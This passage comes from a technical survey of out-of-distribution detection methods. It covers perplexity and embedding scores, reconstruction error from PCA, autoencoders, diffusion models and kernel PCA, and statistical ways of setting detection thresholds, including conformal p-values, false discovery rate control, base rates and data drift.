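*FLatS* argues that most distance-based detectors are density estimators for ID features that implicitly assume a uniform OOD distribution. If so, these detectors would share the weakness of p(x) as a score, even if features are better coordinates than pixels.

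Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. At every step, the fit to the ID features got worse and the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, improved. This shows that a good fit to the ID features does not guarantee good detection, but the result comes from one network and one OOD set. It is also hard to reconcile with the success of Mahalanobis++, which uses an estimated covariance matrix and beat nearest-neighbour distances on most ImageNet models.

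### Perplexity and embedding distance for text

A language model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. It therefore assigns a likelihood to a text just as PixelCNN does to an image. Since every further token lowers the total, the usual measure is perplexity, which averages over the L tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)))

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if each token had been one of 2.8 equally likely tokens. The score is minus the perplexity, so text that the model gives low probability gets a low score.

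Background statistics are also a problem for perplexity. Ren and colleagues treat text as a mixture of very frequent words, such as "the" and "of", and words that carry the meaning. A passage on an unfamiliar subject can have low perplexity if it consists mostly of common words in common sequences.

For models that translate or summarise, perplexity is usually calculated on the output y given the source text x. It therefore estimates p(y | x) rather than p(x), which makes it similar to classifier confidence. A model can assign high probability to each word of a fluent summary even if it has never seen that kind of document before.

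*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) compares perplexity with a score based on embeddings, the vectors that the model computes to represent a text. The embedding score measures how far these vectors lie from those of the training data. The scores were used for selective generation, in which the system withholds outputs that are likely to be poor. Perplexity was a reasonable guide when the inputs resembled the training data. When the inputs differed from it, combining perplexity with the embedding score worked much better. Perplexity seems to provide information about the output, while the embedding score seems to show how familiar the input is.

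*AP-OOD* (2026) connects the two approaches mathematically. A text yields one embedding per token, and the method reduces them to a few weighted averages. It projects each average onto a direction in the embedding space and measures the squared distance d² between the result and the corresponding value for the training data. If the projected values of ID texts follow a normal distribution, then the ID density of a text cannot exceed

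(‖w‖ / √(2π)) · e^(−d²/2)

where w is the vector that defines the direction. With ‖w‖ = 1 and a distance of 4, the limit is 0.00013. A large distance in even one direction therefore guarantees a low ID density, provided the normality assumption holds. A small distance guarantees nothing, because the text may be unusual in a way that none of the chosen directions captures.

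## Reconstruction-error scores

A detector can also compress an input, rebuild it from the compressed version, and compare the copy with the original. The model that does this learns from ID data only, so it should copy familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x̂ is the copy of x, the usual score is minus the squared error:

S(x) = −‖x − x̂‖²

The score needs no class labels, and the model does not have to assign a probability to anything.

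### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest compression method of this kind. It finds the directions in which the training data vary most, keeps the top k and discards the rest. If μ is the mean of the training data and the columns of U_k are the directions kept, the copy is

x̂ = μ + U_k U_kᵀ (x − μ)

The error is therefore the squared length of whatever part of x − μ lies in the discarded directions.

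Suppose the training data have two coordinates, a mean of (0, 0), and standard deviations of 2 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. With k = 1, PCA keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with 0. It rebuilds (2, 0.5) as (2, 0), so the squared error is 0.25. It rebuilds (50, 0) exactly, so the error is 0, the lowest possible, even though the point is 25 standard deviations from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 26 for (2, 0.5) and 625 for (50, 0), so it ranks the two points in the opposite order.

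The PCA error measures how far an input is from a flat surface (here a line) and ignores its position along that surface. *Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes outliers that lie far along a main axis of the data from those that deviate slightly along an axis where the training data hardly vary. The PCA error increases with the second kind of deviation but not with the first.

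Kaur and colleagues also tried a version that fits a separate PCA to each class and takes the lowest error across classes. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, it had an FPR95 of 19.1%, compared with 39.1% for the maximum softmax probability. It missed a cluster of OOD points near the boundary between the classes, where the softmax score did better. Each of the three OOD clusters in this test represents a different kind of outlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such outliers occur in practice.

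### Autoencoders and the capacity problem

An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same with curved surfaces. Its encoder turns an input into a short code, called the bottleneck, which holds only part of the input's information. Its decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the average reconstruction error on ID data.

The size of the bottleneck is hard to choose. If PCA keeps no directions (k = 0), every copy is the training mean, and the score is the distance to that mean. If it keeps every direction, every copy is perfect and all inputs score 0. Similarly, an autoencoder with too small a code copies even ID images badly, and one with spare capacity can learn to pass any input through unchanged.

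In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) varied the capacity of several models and found no setting that worked for all their pairs of datasets. One model was an autoencoder with a memory, which must build its reconstructions from a limited set of stored elements. With pictures of clothes as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, a deeper network with a larger memory raised the AUROC from 56.9% to 91.5%. With house numbers as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the same change lowered it from 98.6% to 89.3%. A developer without OOD examples cannot know which setting to use.

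Very simple inputs cause a separate problem because almost any network can copy them with low error. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the pixels of a house-number picture have a standard deviation of 0.1. A flat patch of the picture's average colour would have a mean squared error of only 0.01. If the pixels of a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.3, a copy that captures 85% of the variance still has an error of 0.0135. The photograph gets the worse score even though its copy is much more faithful.

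Reconstruction error has the same bias towards simple images as density scores. Graham and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, and it had an AUROC of only 3.2% at detecting house numbers, below the 6.1% they got from Glow's likelihood. With the datasets swapped, the autoencoder reached 99.4%.

One proposed fix is to add to the reconstruction error the Mahalanobis distance between the input's code and the codes of the training data. In the PCA example, this would catch (50, 0), whose code of 50 is far from the training codes. In tests by Graham and colleagues, this raised the AUROC for clothes against digits from 75.0% to 94.9%, but the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was still only 4.5%.

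### Perfect copies far from the training data

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) examines how far the example of (50, 0) extends to neural networks. For PCA, Bouman and Heskes prove that points with zero error exist at any distance from the training data. The proof projects the training data onto the kept directions, starts at the edge of the projected data, and moves outward along those directions. Every point on this path has zero error, and the path gets arbitrarily far from all the training points. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same surface as PCA if training reaches the optimum, so the proof covers it too.

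For ReLU networks, Bouman and Heskes give an example rather than a general proof. If all training points lie on the diagonal, at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, a small ReLU autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly, and it will also reconstruct (1000, 1000) perfectly. They argue that the set of active ReLU units stops changing beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one. A ReLU classifier's confidence can rise far from the data for a similar reason. However, if the encoder and decoder don't match exactly in that region, the error eventually grows with distance.

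They then trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data. When networks with ReLU units were trained on 100 points from a single Gaussian, the error was lower in an area well outside the data than in much of the area the data occupied. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, reconstructed distant points poorly, which is what detection requires. But when the training data formed two clusters, these networks had a strip of low error between the clusters.

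In the last test, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of only two numbers. They searched the possible codes for one that gave a low error, decoded it and fed the resulting image back in. The image shared some strokes with the training digits but didn't look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, whereas the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error on a real digit was 1.61. A network with a code this small can't simply copy its input, so spare capacity doesn't explain the result.

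These images are decoder outputs found by searching for the worst case. The test shows that such blind spots exist and that an attacker could exploit them, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary OOD images fall into them. Bouman and Heskes also report that the problem did not arise in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes a blind spot vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One low-error region contained slanted 1s, which a detector ought to accept.

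This inconsistency is itself a problem for developers, because they can't tell from good results on ID data whether there is a blind spot. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before use. A grid search is enough for two-number codes. For larger codes, they suggest an optimisation that adjusts the code step by step to find unfamiliar images with low error.

### Rebuilding images with diffusion models

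Graham and colleagues avoid the choice of a bottleneck by using a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from ID images. The noisy version of an image x at noise level t is

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · noise

where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises from 0 to 1,000. At a_t = 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A little noise leaves nearly all the information in place, while at the highest level nothing of the input survives and the model generates a new image. The amount of noise therefore acts as a bottleneck that the user can change without retraining. The method works as follows:

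1. Add noise to the input at 100 different levels.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise from each version.
3. Compare each of the 100 copies with the input, using two error measures.
4. Express each of the 200 errors in standard deviations above or below its average on held-out ID images.
5. Average the results and put a minus sign in front.

A model trained on house numbers produced recognisable copies of ID images up to a noise level of 500 or 600. Its copies of OOD images began to differ from the originals at around 100 and had almost nothing in common with them by 400.

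The two error measures are the mean squared error of the pixels and LPIPS, which feeds both images into AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compares the features. The table shows how much each part of the method contributes, in AUROC. The first three columns of results use only squared error.

| ID data, OOD data | Autoencoder | Diffusion, one noise level | Diffusion, 100 levels | 100 levels, both measures |
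|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, digits | 75.0% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 3.2% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 75.3% | 60.2% | 70.3% | 68.5% |
| Faces, CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 80.2% | 86.3% | 99.0% |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 90.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, the same images upside down | 50.1% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% |

Most of the improvement on house numbers comes from LPIPS, although Graham and colleagues present the range of noise levels as the main advance. With squared error alone, the detector still does worse than chance on that pair, even using all 100 noise levels. The complete detector also depends on more than the ID data, because LPIPS uses AlexNet features learned from a large collection of labelled photographs. LPIPS alone is also unreliable. With house numbers as ID data and faces as OOD data, its AUROC was 87.5%, compared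 with 99.7% for squared error.

The complete method outperformed the strongest rival in the comparison on 13 of 15 pairs of datasets. That rival checks several statistics of a Glow model instead of the likelihood alone. The complete method's AUROC was near 50% for mirror images of CIFAR-10 pictures and of faces, but this is hardly a fault, since a mirrored face still looks like an ordinary face. On medical images, with one kind of scan as ID data and five others as OOD data, its AUROC was at least 99.3%. This is an easy test, since a hand X-ray looks very different from a CT scan of the head. A hospital would more often need to detect a poor scan of the right body part.

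The main drawback is the amount of computation, because removing noise takes many small steps and each step is a full run of the network. With 1,000 steps from the highest noise level, the 100 copies would take 50,500 runs per image. A faster sampling method reduces this to 5,050. Making 25 copies takes 1,225 runs and lowers the AUROC by 0.6 points on average, and making 13 takes 637 runs and lowers it by 1.5 points. A softmax score needs no extra runs. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical imaging, where a warning within minutes may be soon enough, but less so for self-driving cars.

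Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues (2023) made a parallel proposal, which also corrupts images and restores them with a diffusion model. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies Graham and colleagues' method to medical scans, with separate models for the brain and the abdomen. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts the idea to a case where ID and OOD inputs are both satellite images. Diffusion models settle the overall layout of an image at high noise levels and fill in the details at low ones. Satellite images differ mainly in their details, so the detector uses low noise levels. One of its scores removes the noise in a single step and averages the error over several random noise samples, which takes only one model run per noise sample.

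*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that input complexity strongly affects the result when the score is a diffusion model's likelihood rather than its reconstruction error.

### Rebuilding features

A post-hoc detector can apply PCA to a classifier's features instead of the pixels. This takes very little computation, but the plain reconstruction error is a poor score. In *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) reduced the 2,048 features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 to 256 principal components and found that the errors of ID and OOD images largely overlapped.

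To find out why, they split the error into two factors. If h is the feature vector, μ the training mean, and θ the angle between h − μ and its projection onto the kept directions, then

‖h − ĥ‖ = ‖h − μ‖ · sin θ

The angle is smaller for ID images because PCA fits its directions to them. But ID features also lie further from the mean, which raises their error and cancels the effect of the smaller angle. For example, if an ID image has a distance of 20 and a sine of 0.36, and an OOD image has a distance of 18 and a sine of 0.40, multiplying distance by sine gives an error of 7.2 for both.

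Guan and colleagues support the explanation with estimates of the average squared distance from the mean. The lower bound for ImageNet is 393, and the upper bounds for the four OOD sets range from 334 to 388. These bounds assume a particular skewed distribution for each feature, and the gap is small for textures, which have the upper bound of 388. Guan and colleagues do not explain why features vary more on ID data.

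Their remedy is to divide the error by the length of the feature vector:

r(x) = ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

If the ID and OOD feature vectors in the example have lengths of 30 and 27, the errors after division are 0.24 and 0.27, so the OOD image now has the larger error. The division relies on ID features being longer, as they were in this network. Müller and Hein found pretrained models in which OOD features are longer, and there the division would remove a difference that helps detection.

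Even after the correction, Guan and colleagues describe the separation as weak. They use r(x) only with other scores, such as energy, much as ViM adds information from the discarded directions to the logits. The combined score was not very sensitive to the number of components and still worked well when PCA kept only 70% of the variation in the features.

### Kernel PCA

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest that PCA fails on features because no flat surface separates ID from OOD inputs. Kernel PCA first maps the features to a new space and then looks for a flat surface there, which corresponds to a curved one among the original features. A kernel k(z₁, z₂) measures how similar two inputs are in the new space. The Gaussian kernel is

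k(z₁, z₂) = e^(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* gives the squared error as

k(z, z) − Σ φ_m(z)²

where φ_m(z) is the coordinate of the mapped input along the m-th kept component. For a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z) is always 1. Apart from a correction for the mean, a point such as (50, 0) has almost no similarity to any training point, so all its coordinates are close to 0 and its error is close to the maximum of 1. In principle, the Gaussian kernel therefore solves the problem of distant points with zero error.

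On real features, however, the Gaussian kernel alone detected OOD inputs very badly. Fang and colleagues got good results only after scaling the features to length 1, an idea they took from the nearest-neighbour score. In a longer paper, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trace the need for scaling to the step where PCA subtracts the ID mean. When OOD features differ in length from ID features, their mean is far from the ID mean, so subtracting the ID mean distorts their projections.

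Scaling brings back part of the original weakness, because (2, 0) and (50, 0) become the same point. The detector responds to unfamiliar directions in feature space but no longer to unusual lengths.

The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on ImageNet, as reported in the 2024 paper. SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
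|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.0% | 68.8% | 76.3% | 11.8% | 54.0% |
| Kernel PCA, scaling only | 67.3% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 8.3% | 58.4% |
| Kernel PCA, scaling and Gaussian kernel | 50.1% | 62.6% | 72.8% | 9.0% | 48.6% |

Kernel PCA with both steps has the best average of the four, but its lead over energy comes from textures. Averaged over the other three sets, its FPR95 is 61.8%, slightly worse than energy's 60.0%. But it beats nearest neighbours on every set, which suggests that a smooth surface fitted to the training features can replace the features themselves.

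It is also faster than nearest neighbours and needs less stored data. Scoring an image takes 0.09 milliseconds and uses 29 megabytes of stored data, compared with 16 milliseconds and 20 gigabytes for nearest neighbours. Exact kernel PCA would need the similarity of every pair of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, which is over a trillion numbers. Fang and colleagues instead approximate the Gaussian kernel with 4,096 cosine functions that have random frequencies, and run ordinary PCA on their values.

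The 2025 paper adds another approximation, which describes each input by its similarity to a few selected training images. Fang and colleagues select the images with the lowest energy scores, which tend to lie at the sparse edge of the ID data. Random selection would cover this edge poorly, so ordinary ID inputs there would have large errors, and the threshold would have to be looser to accept them.

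With kernel PCA, the developer still has to choose settings. Fang and colleagues list the hand-picked kernels and their carefully tuned parameters as a limitation. In *A Systematic Analysis*, the settings to tune include the kernel width, the number of selected training images (2,000 to 5,000) and the share of the variance to keep (85% to 99%). The share of the variance again determines the size of the bottleneck.

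## Setting a fixed threshold

A score needs a threshold τ to become a detector. When developers choose τ, they usually have plenty of ID inputs but no sample of the OOD inputs that the model will receive in use. The usual rule therefore controls only how many ID inputs the detector flags by mistake.

### The 95% rule

The developer computes scores for ID inputs held out of training and sets τ at the 5th percentile of those scores. With 1,000 of these calibration inputs, τ is the 50th lowest score. About 95% of future ID inputs should then pass. *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022), a study of encrypted network traffic, describes this as the typical setting. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) also use the 5th percentile in computing a score. Their detector gives an input a bonus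 for having a stable score under random noise, but only if its median score is above the 5th percentile of held-out ID data.

The calibration inputs must be new to the model because training inputs tend to score higher than other ID inputs. Nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 is an extreme case, since every training input is its own nearest neighbour and scores 0. Setting τ to the 5th percentile of these scores gives τ = 0, which would flag everything except exact copies of training inputs. The effect is milder with other scores. For example, if 5% of training images have a softmax confidence below 0.99 but 15% of new ID images do, a threshold set on the training images will flag three times as many ID inputs as intended.

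A finite calibration set gives only an estimate of the 5th percentile. For n calibration inputs, the standard error of the resulting flag rate is about

√(0.05 × 0.95 / n)

For a detector meant to flag 5% of ID inputs, the standard error of the actual rate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 calibration inputs, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. With 1,000 inputs, the detector will usually flag between 3.7% and 6.4% of ID inputs. Stricter thresholds have a larger relative error because fewer calibration scores lie near them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a detector meant to flag 1% of ID inputs could easily flag 1.5%.

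Some researchers also use OOD data to choose τ. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification and Unknown Data Detection* (2022) compared the classifier's confidence on known and unknown traffic, tried several thresholds and chose 0.97, which gave the best combination of accuracy and detection of unknown traffic. According to *STOOD-X Methodology* (Luengo and Herrera, 2025), thresholds for distance-based detectors usually come from such a search. The reversed version of FPR95, which sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, also requires OOD test data. A user who doesn't have that data can't reproduce the threshold, and has little reason to expect the same detection rate on other OOD inputs.

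Luengo and Herrera replace the search with a rank test that compares a new input's distances to its nearest neighbours with distances among ID inputs. They flag the input at a significance level chosen in advance. This level has a clearer meaning than a raw distance, but it may not equal the share of ID inputs flagged. Rank tests of this kind assume independent observations, and distances measured from the same input are not independent.

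### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference is a branch of statistics that attaches guaranteed error rates to the output of any model. For OOD detection, it converts a score into a p-value by comparing it with the n calibration scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 29 of 999 calibration inputs score no higher than x, the p-value is 30/1,000 = 0.03.

For an ID input, the probability of getting a p-value of t or less is at most t. This is because, if x is in-distribution, its score and the 999 calibration scores are 1,000 draws from the same distribution, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. It has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50, and ties can only lower this chance. Flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.05 is thus the percentile rule with the new input included in the count.

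With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a developer needs at least 19 inputs to flag anything at the 5% level and at least 999 at the 0.1% level.

The guarantee covers only ID inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it but catch only 5% of OOD inputs. The p-value is also not the probability that x is in-distribution, since that probability also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

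The ranking argument requires the new input and the calibration inputs to be exchangeable, which *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the calibration inputs are a thousand video frames from one sunny drive, a new frame from a rainy drive is not exchangeable with them, even if the developer considers rainy roads normal inputs.

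Another limitation is that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A developer has only one, and an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms for as long as the detector runs. Bates and colleagues therefore construct a larger p-value that is valid at every cut-off at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. For 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The same method also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for every possible τ, so a developer can choose τ after looking at the calibration scores.

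A developer who needs only one cut-off can use the search procedure in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) to find one that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a limit of 5% and δ = 10%, the cut-off τ moves from the 50th lowest calibration score to the 41st. This lower cut-off makes the detector miss somewhat more OOD inputs.

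### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 40%. With τ at the 5th percentile, the detector catches 600 of the OOD inputs. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 ID inputs, or 49,950. Only 600 of its 50,550 alarms, about 1.2%, are correct.

The same detector looks far better when OOD inputs are common:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of alarms that are right |
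|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |

AUROC is the same in all four rows because it always compares one ID input with one OOD input. If the two groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an FPR95 of 40% corresponds to an AUROC of 91%, which many papers would report as a good result.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs. Under the same normal distributions, lowering τ until the detector flags only 0.1% of ID inputs still leaves 999 false alarms, and the detector then catches only 117 of the 1,000 OOD inputs. Only about one in ten flagged inputs is OOD.

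AUROC can also hide differences between detectors at the threshold in use, because it averages over all thresholds. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) compared two scores for rejecting unknown applications in encrypted traffic: distance to the nearest class average and maximum softmax probability. Their AUROCs differed by no more than the variation between training runs. But when each threshold was set to accept 95% of the known traffic, the distance score accepted 34% of the unknown traffic and the softmax score accepted 61%. This improvement is useful, but it does not solve the base-rate problem. If one input in 1,000 were unknown, only 1.3% of the alarms would be correct with the distance score and 0.8% with the softmax score.

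### Weighing the two errors

The 5% in the usual rule is a convention that makes detectors comparable. The right flag rate for a real system depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C_false be the cost of flagging an ID input, C_missed the cost of accepting an OOD input, π the share of OOD inputs and r(x) the density ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x). Flagging x is cheaper on average when

r(x) > (C_false / C_missed) × (1 − π) / π

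Suppose a false alarm wastes a minute of someone's time, and a missed OOD input does as much harm as 100 false alarms. If 1,000 in a million inputs are OOD, the system should flag an input only if it is at least about ten times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one. The detector with normally distributed scores then flags 1.5% of ID inputs and catches 40% of OOD inputs. The total harm is equivalent to about 75,700 false alarms, compared with 89,950 under the 95% rule and 100,000 with no detector.

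If the loss from a missed OOD input is 1,000 units instead, the best threshold flags 17% of ID inputs and catches 83% of OOD inputs. If both errors carry the same loss, the best threshold flags almost nothing, so the detector provides almost no benefit.

A developer rarely knows π or the distribution of OOD scores, so they usually can't do this calculation. But they often know how many alarms people can review. If reviewers can handle 1,000 alarms per million inputs, τ should be near the 0.1th percentile of the ID scores, and estimating that percentile well takes many thousands of calibration inputs. Choosing τ this way makes the workload predictable, but the number of missed OOD inputs remains unknown.

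### Controlling the share of wrong alarms

A user who checks inputs in batches can aim directly at the share of wrong alarms. The false discovery rate is the expected share of ID inputs among all the inputs flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995, keeps it below a chosen level α in three steps:

1. Sort the p-values of the m inputs from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m.
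3. Flag the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

For ten inputs and α = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.021 and 0.045 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags three inputs. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 would flag four.

Conformal p-values from one batch are dependent because they share a calibration set, and an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate. Other standard methods fail, including Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any outliers. The test is supposed to raise a false alarm for 5% of clean batches, but with conformal p-values and large batches three times the size of the calibration set, it does so for 20.5%.

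The procedure can keep the false discovery rate low by flagging nothing. With the same million inputs, 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 10%, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and the procedure flags inputs with this value only if there are at least 10,000 of them. About 1,000 ID inputs will score below every calibration input by chance, and there are only 1,000 OOD inputs, so the total cannot realistically reach 10,000. A much larger calibration set would remove this obstacle, but the score would still have to place many OOD inputs below nearly all ID inputs.

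The false discovery rate is also only an average, so the actual share of wrong alarms in a given batch can be well above α. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) criticises existing methods because they control this average, while a user may care about the actual share in the batch at hand.

### When the data drift

A fixed threshold keeps its intended flag rate only if ID scores keep the distribution they had during calibration. If a new camera or a change of season lowers the scores of ordinary inputs, the detector flags more of them. If scores are normally distributed, a drop of half a standard deviation raises the flag rate from 5% to 12.6%, and a drop of one standard deviation raises it to 26%. Drift can also raise ID scores. The detector then flags fewer ID inputs than intended, and the developer may not notice that τ is out of date.

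*Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) describes detectors tuned to flag 5% of the harmless traffic in the validation data. On harmless traffic from a different network, the researchers found rejection rates above 70%. They had expected this because that traffic differs from the training data, but an operator who moved such a detector to a new network without recalibrating it would still have to switch it off.

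Recomputing τ from recent inputs can set it too low, because some of those inputs may be OOD. If τ is set at the 5th percentile and 2% of the new calibration set consists of OOD inputs with very low scores, those inputs take up two of the five percentage points below τ, and the detector flags only about 3% of ID inputs. The lower τ also makes the detector more likely to accept further OOD inputs of the same kind.

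The overall flag rate is a useful warning of drift but a poor guide to the number of OOD inputs. In the base-rate example, the 1,000 OOD inputs raise the flag rate from 5% to 5.06%, a change less than a tenth the size of the 0.7-point calibration error. A jump to 12% could come from harmless drift or from many OOD inputs, and someone has to look at the flagged inputs to find out which.

Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to covariate shift, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes. The extended method gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new data. This requires an estimate of how the input distribution has changed, so the method suits a known change, such as a different mix of patients, better than an unexpected one.

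Retraining the model changes the scores, which also makes τ out of date. The developer may even have to reconsider which score to use. Across 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that detection depended strongly on the combination of training strategy and detector.

### One threshold or several

A single global threshold can flag 5% of ID inputs overall but flag some classes far more often than others. Suppose 90% of ID inputs belong to common classes and 10% to rare ones. A detector that flags 3% of common-class inputs and 23% of rare-class inputs flags exactly 5% overall.

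Such differences are likely when the training data are unbalanced. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) write in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* that models typically mistake inputs from rare classes for OOD inputs and assign OOD inputs to common classes. A global threshold is therefore too strict for the rare classes and too lenient for the common ones. Feng and colleagues address the problem in training, with a temperature that varies by class, and do not change the decision rule.

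The developer can instead set a separate threshold for each class by grouping the calibration inputs by predicted class and taking the 5th percentile of the scores in each group. This equalises the groups' false-alarm rates. The main drawback is that it needs more calibration data. A thousand calibration inputs spread over 100 classes leave ten per class, too few to flag anything at the 5% level. Even with 100 per class, each false-alarm rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

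Even with equal false-alarm rates, the detector can miss more OOD inputs in some classes than in others. If a rare class has widely scattered scores, its threshold has to be low, and OOD inputs that the classifier assigns to that class will pass more easily. This may be a poor choice for a medical classifier, since the rare class is often the serious disease. Inputs are also grouped by predicted class, so the false-alarm rate for a true class can still differ from 5% if the classifier often mistakes it for another.

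Adaptive thresholds use information other than the class. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, observe that outliers often cluster in time, place or group; cyberattacks, for instance, may concentrate in particular hours. Their method divides each input's p-value by a weight, which is larger where outliers seem more common. If the weight is 2 at night and 0.5 by day, a cut-off of 0.02 on the weighted p-values is the same as a cut-off on the original p-values of 0.04 at night and 0.01 by day.

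The weighted values are no longer valid p-values, so the method needs a second calibration. It pairs every test input with a held-out ID input, the mirror, and gives both the same weight. If the test input is itself in-distribution, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the lower value. The number of pairs in which the mirror falls below the cut-off and has the lower value therefore estimates the number of false alarms. For a cut-off t, the estimated share of wrong alarms is

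(1 + pairs in which the mirror is lower and at most t) / (pairs in which the test input is lower and at most t)

The method uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this share at or below α. If the test input wins in 40 pairs and the mirror in 3, the estimate is (3 + 1)/40 = 10%.

This method controls the false discovery rate and, unlike ordinary conformal methods, allows the weights to depend on the test data. But it needs as many mirrors as test inputs. It also works on batches, so it suits a daily review of transactions better than a car that must check each camera frame as it arrives. A fixed global threshold is cruder, but it gives an immediate answer and requires only one number from the calibration data.

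### Rejecting unknown network traffic

In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of threshold affects the classification of internet traffic. They set τ by the rejection rate, the share of all inputs, ID or OOD, that the detector flags. One of their classifiers separated harmless traffic from malware and the other identified applications. Both used only the size and direction of the packets. Without a detector, adding unknown classes to the test data reduced accuracy from 98% to 73% for the malware classifier and from 94% to 74% for the application classifier.

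The table shows the effect of raising the rejection rate from 10% to 30%. The GradBP detector flags inputs that produce a large gradient, meaning that a training step on them would change the network a lot.

| Task and detector | OOD inputs caught | ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, ODIN | 31% to 66% | 3% to 18% |
| Malware, GradBP | 30% to 82% | 3% to 12% |
| Applications, ODIN | 21% to 70% | 7% to 20% |
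| Applications, GradBP | 20% to 59% | 7% to 22% |

According to the abstract, the share of ID inputs flagged (the paper's "false detection rate") may rise by less than 10%. This is true in only one of the four cases, and in the other three the share rose by 13 to 15 points.

Much of the gain in detection comes from the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. Judging from the figures, about a quarter of the inputs in the malware test were OOD. At a rejection rate of 10%, even a perfect detector could have caught only 40% of them, and ODIN caught 31%, not far below that limit. At a rejection rate of 30%, a perfect detector could have caught them all.

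The additional alarms were also less reliable. For ODIN on the malware task, about 78% of the alarms were correct at a rejection rate of 10%, but only about 44% of those added by raising the rate to 30% were correct. When the rate rose from 30% to 50%, only about one additional alarm in nine was correct, and accuracy on the accepted inputs stayed at 87%. GradBP benefited more from the higher rate. At 50%, it caught 98% of OOD inputs and accuracy on the accepted inputs reached 99%, but it also flagged a third of the ID inputs.

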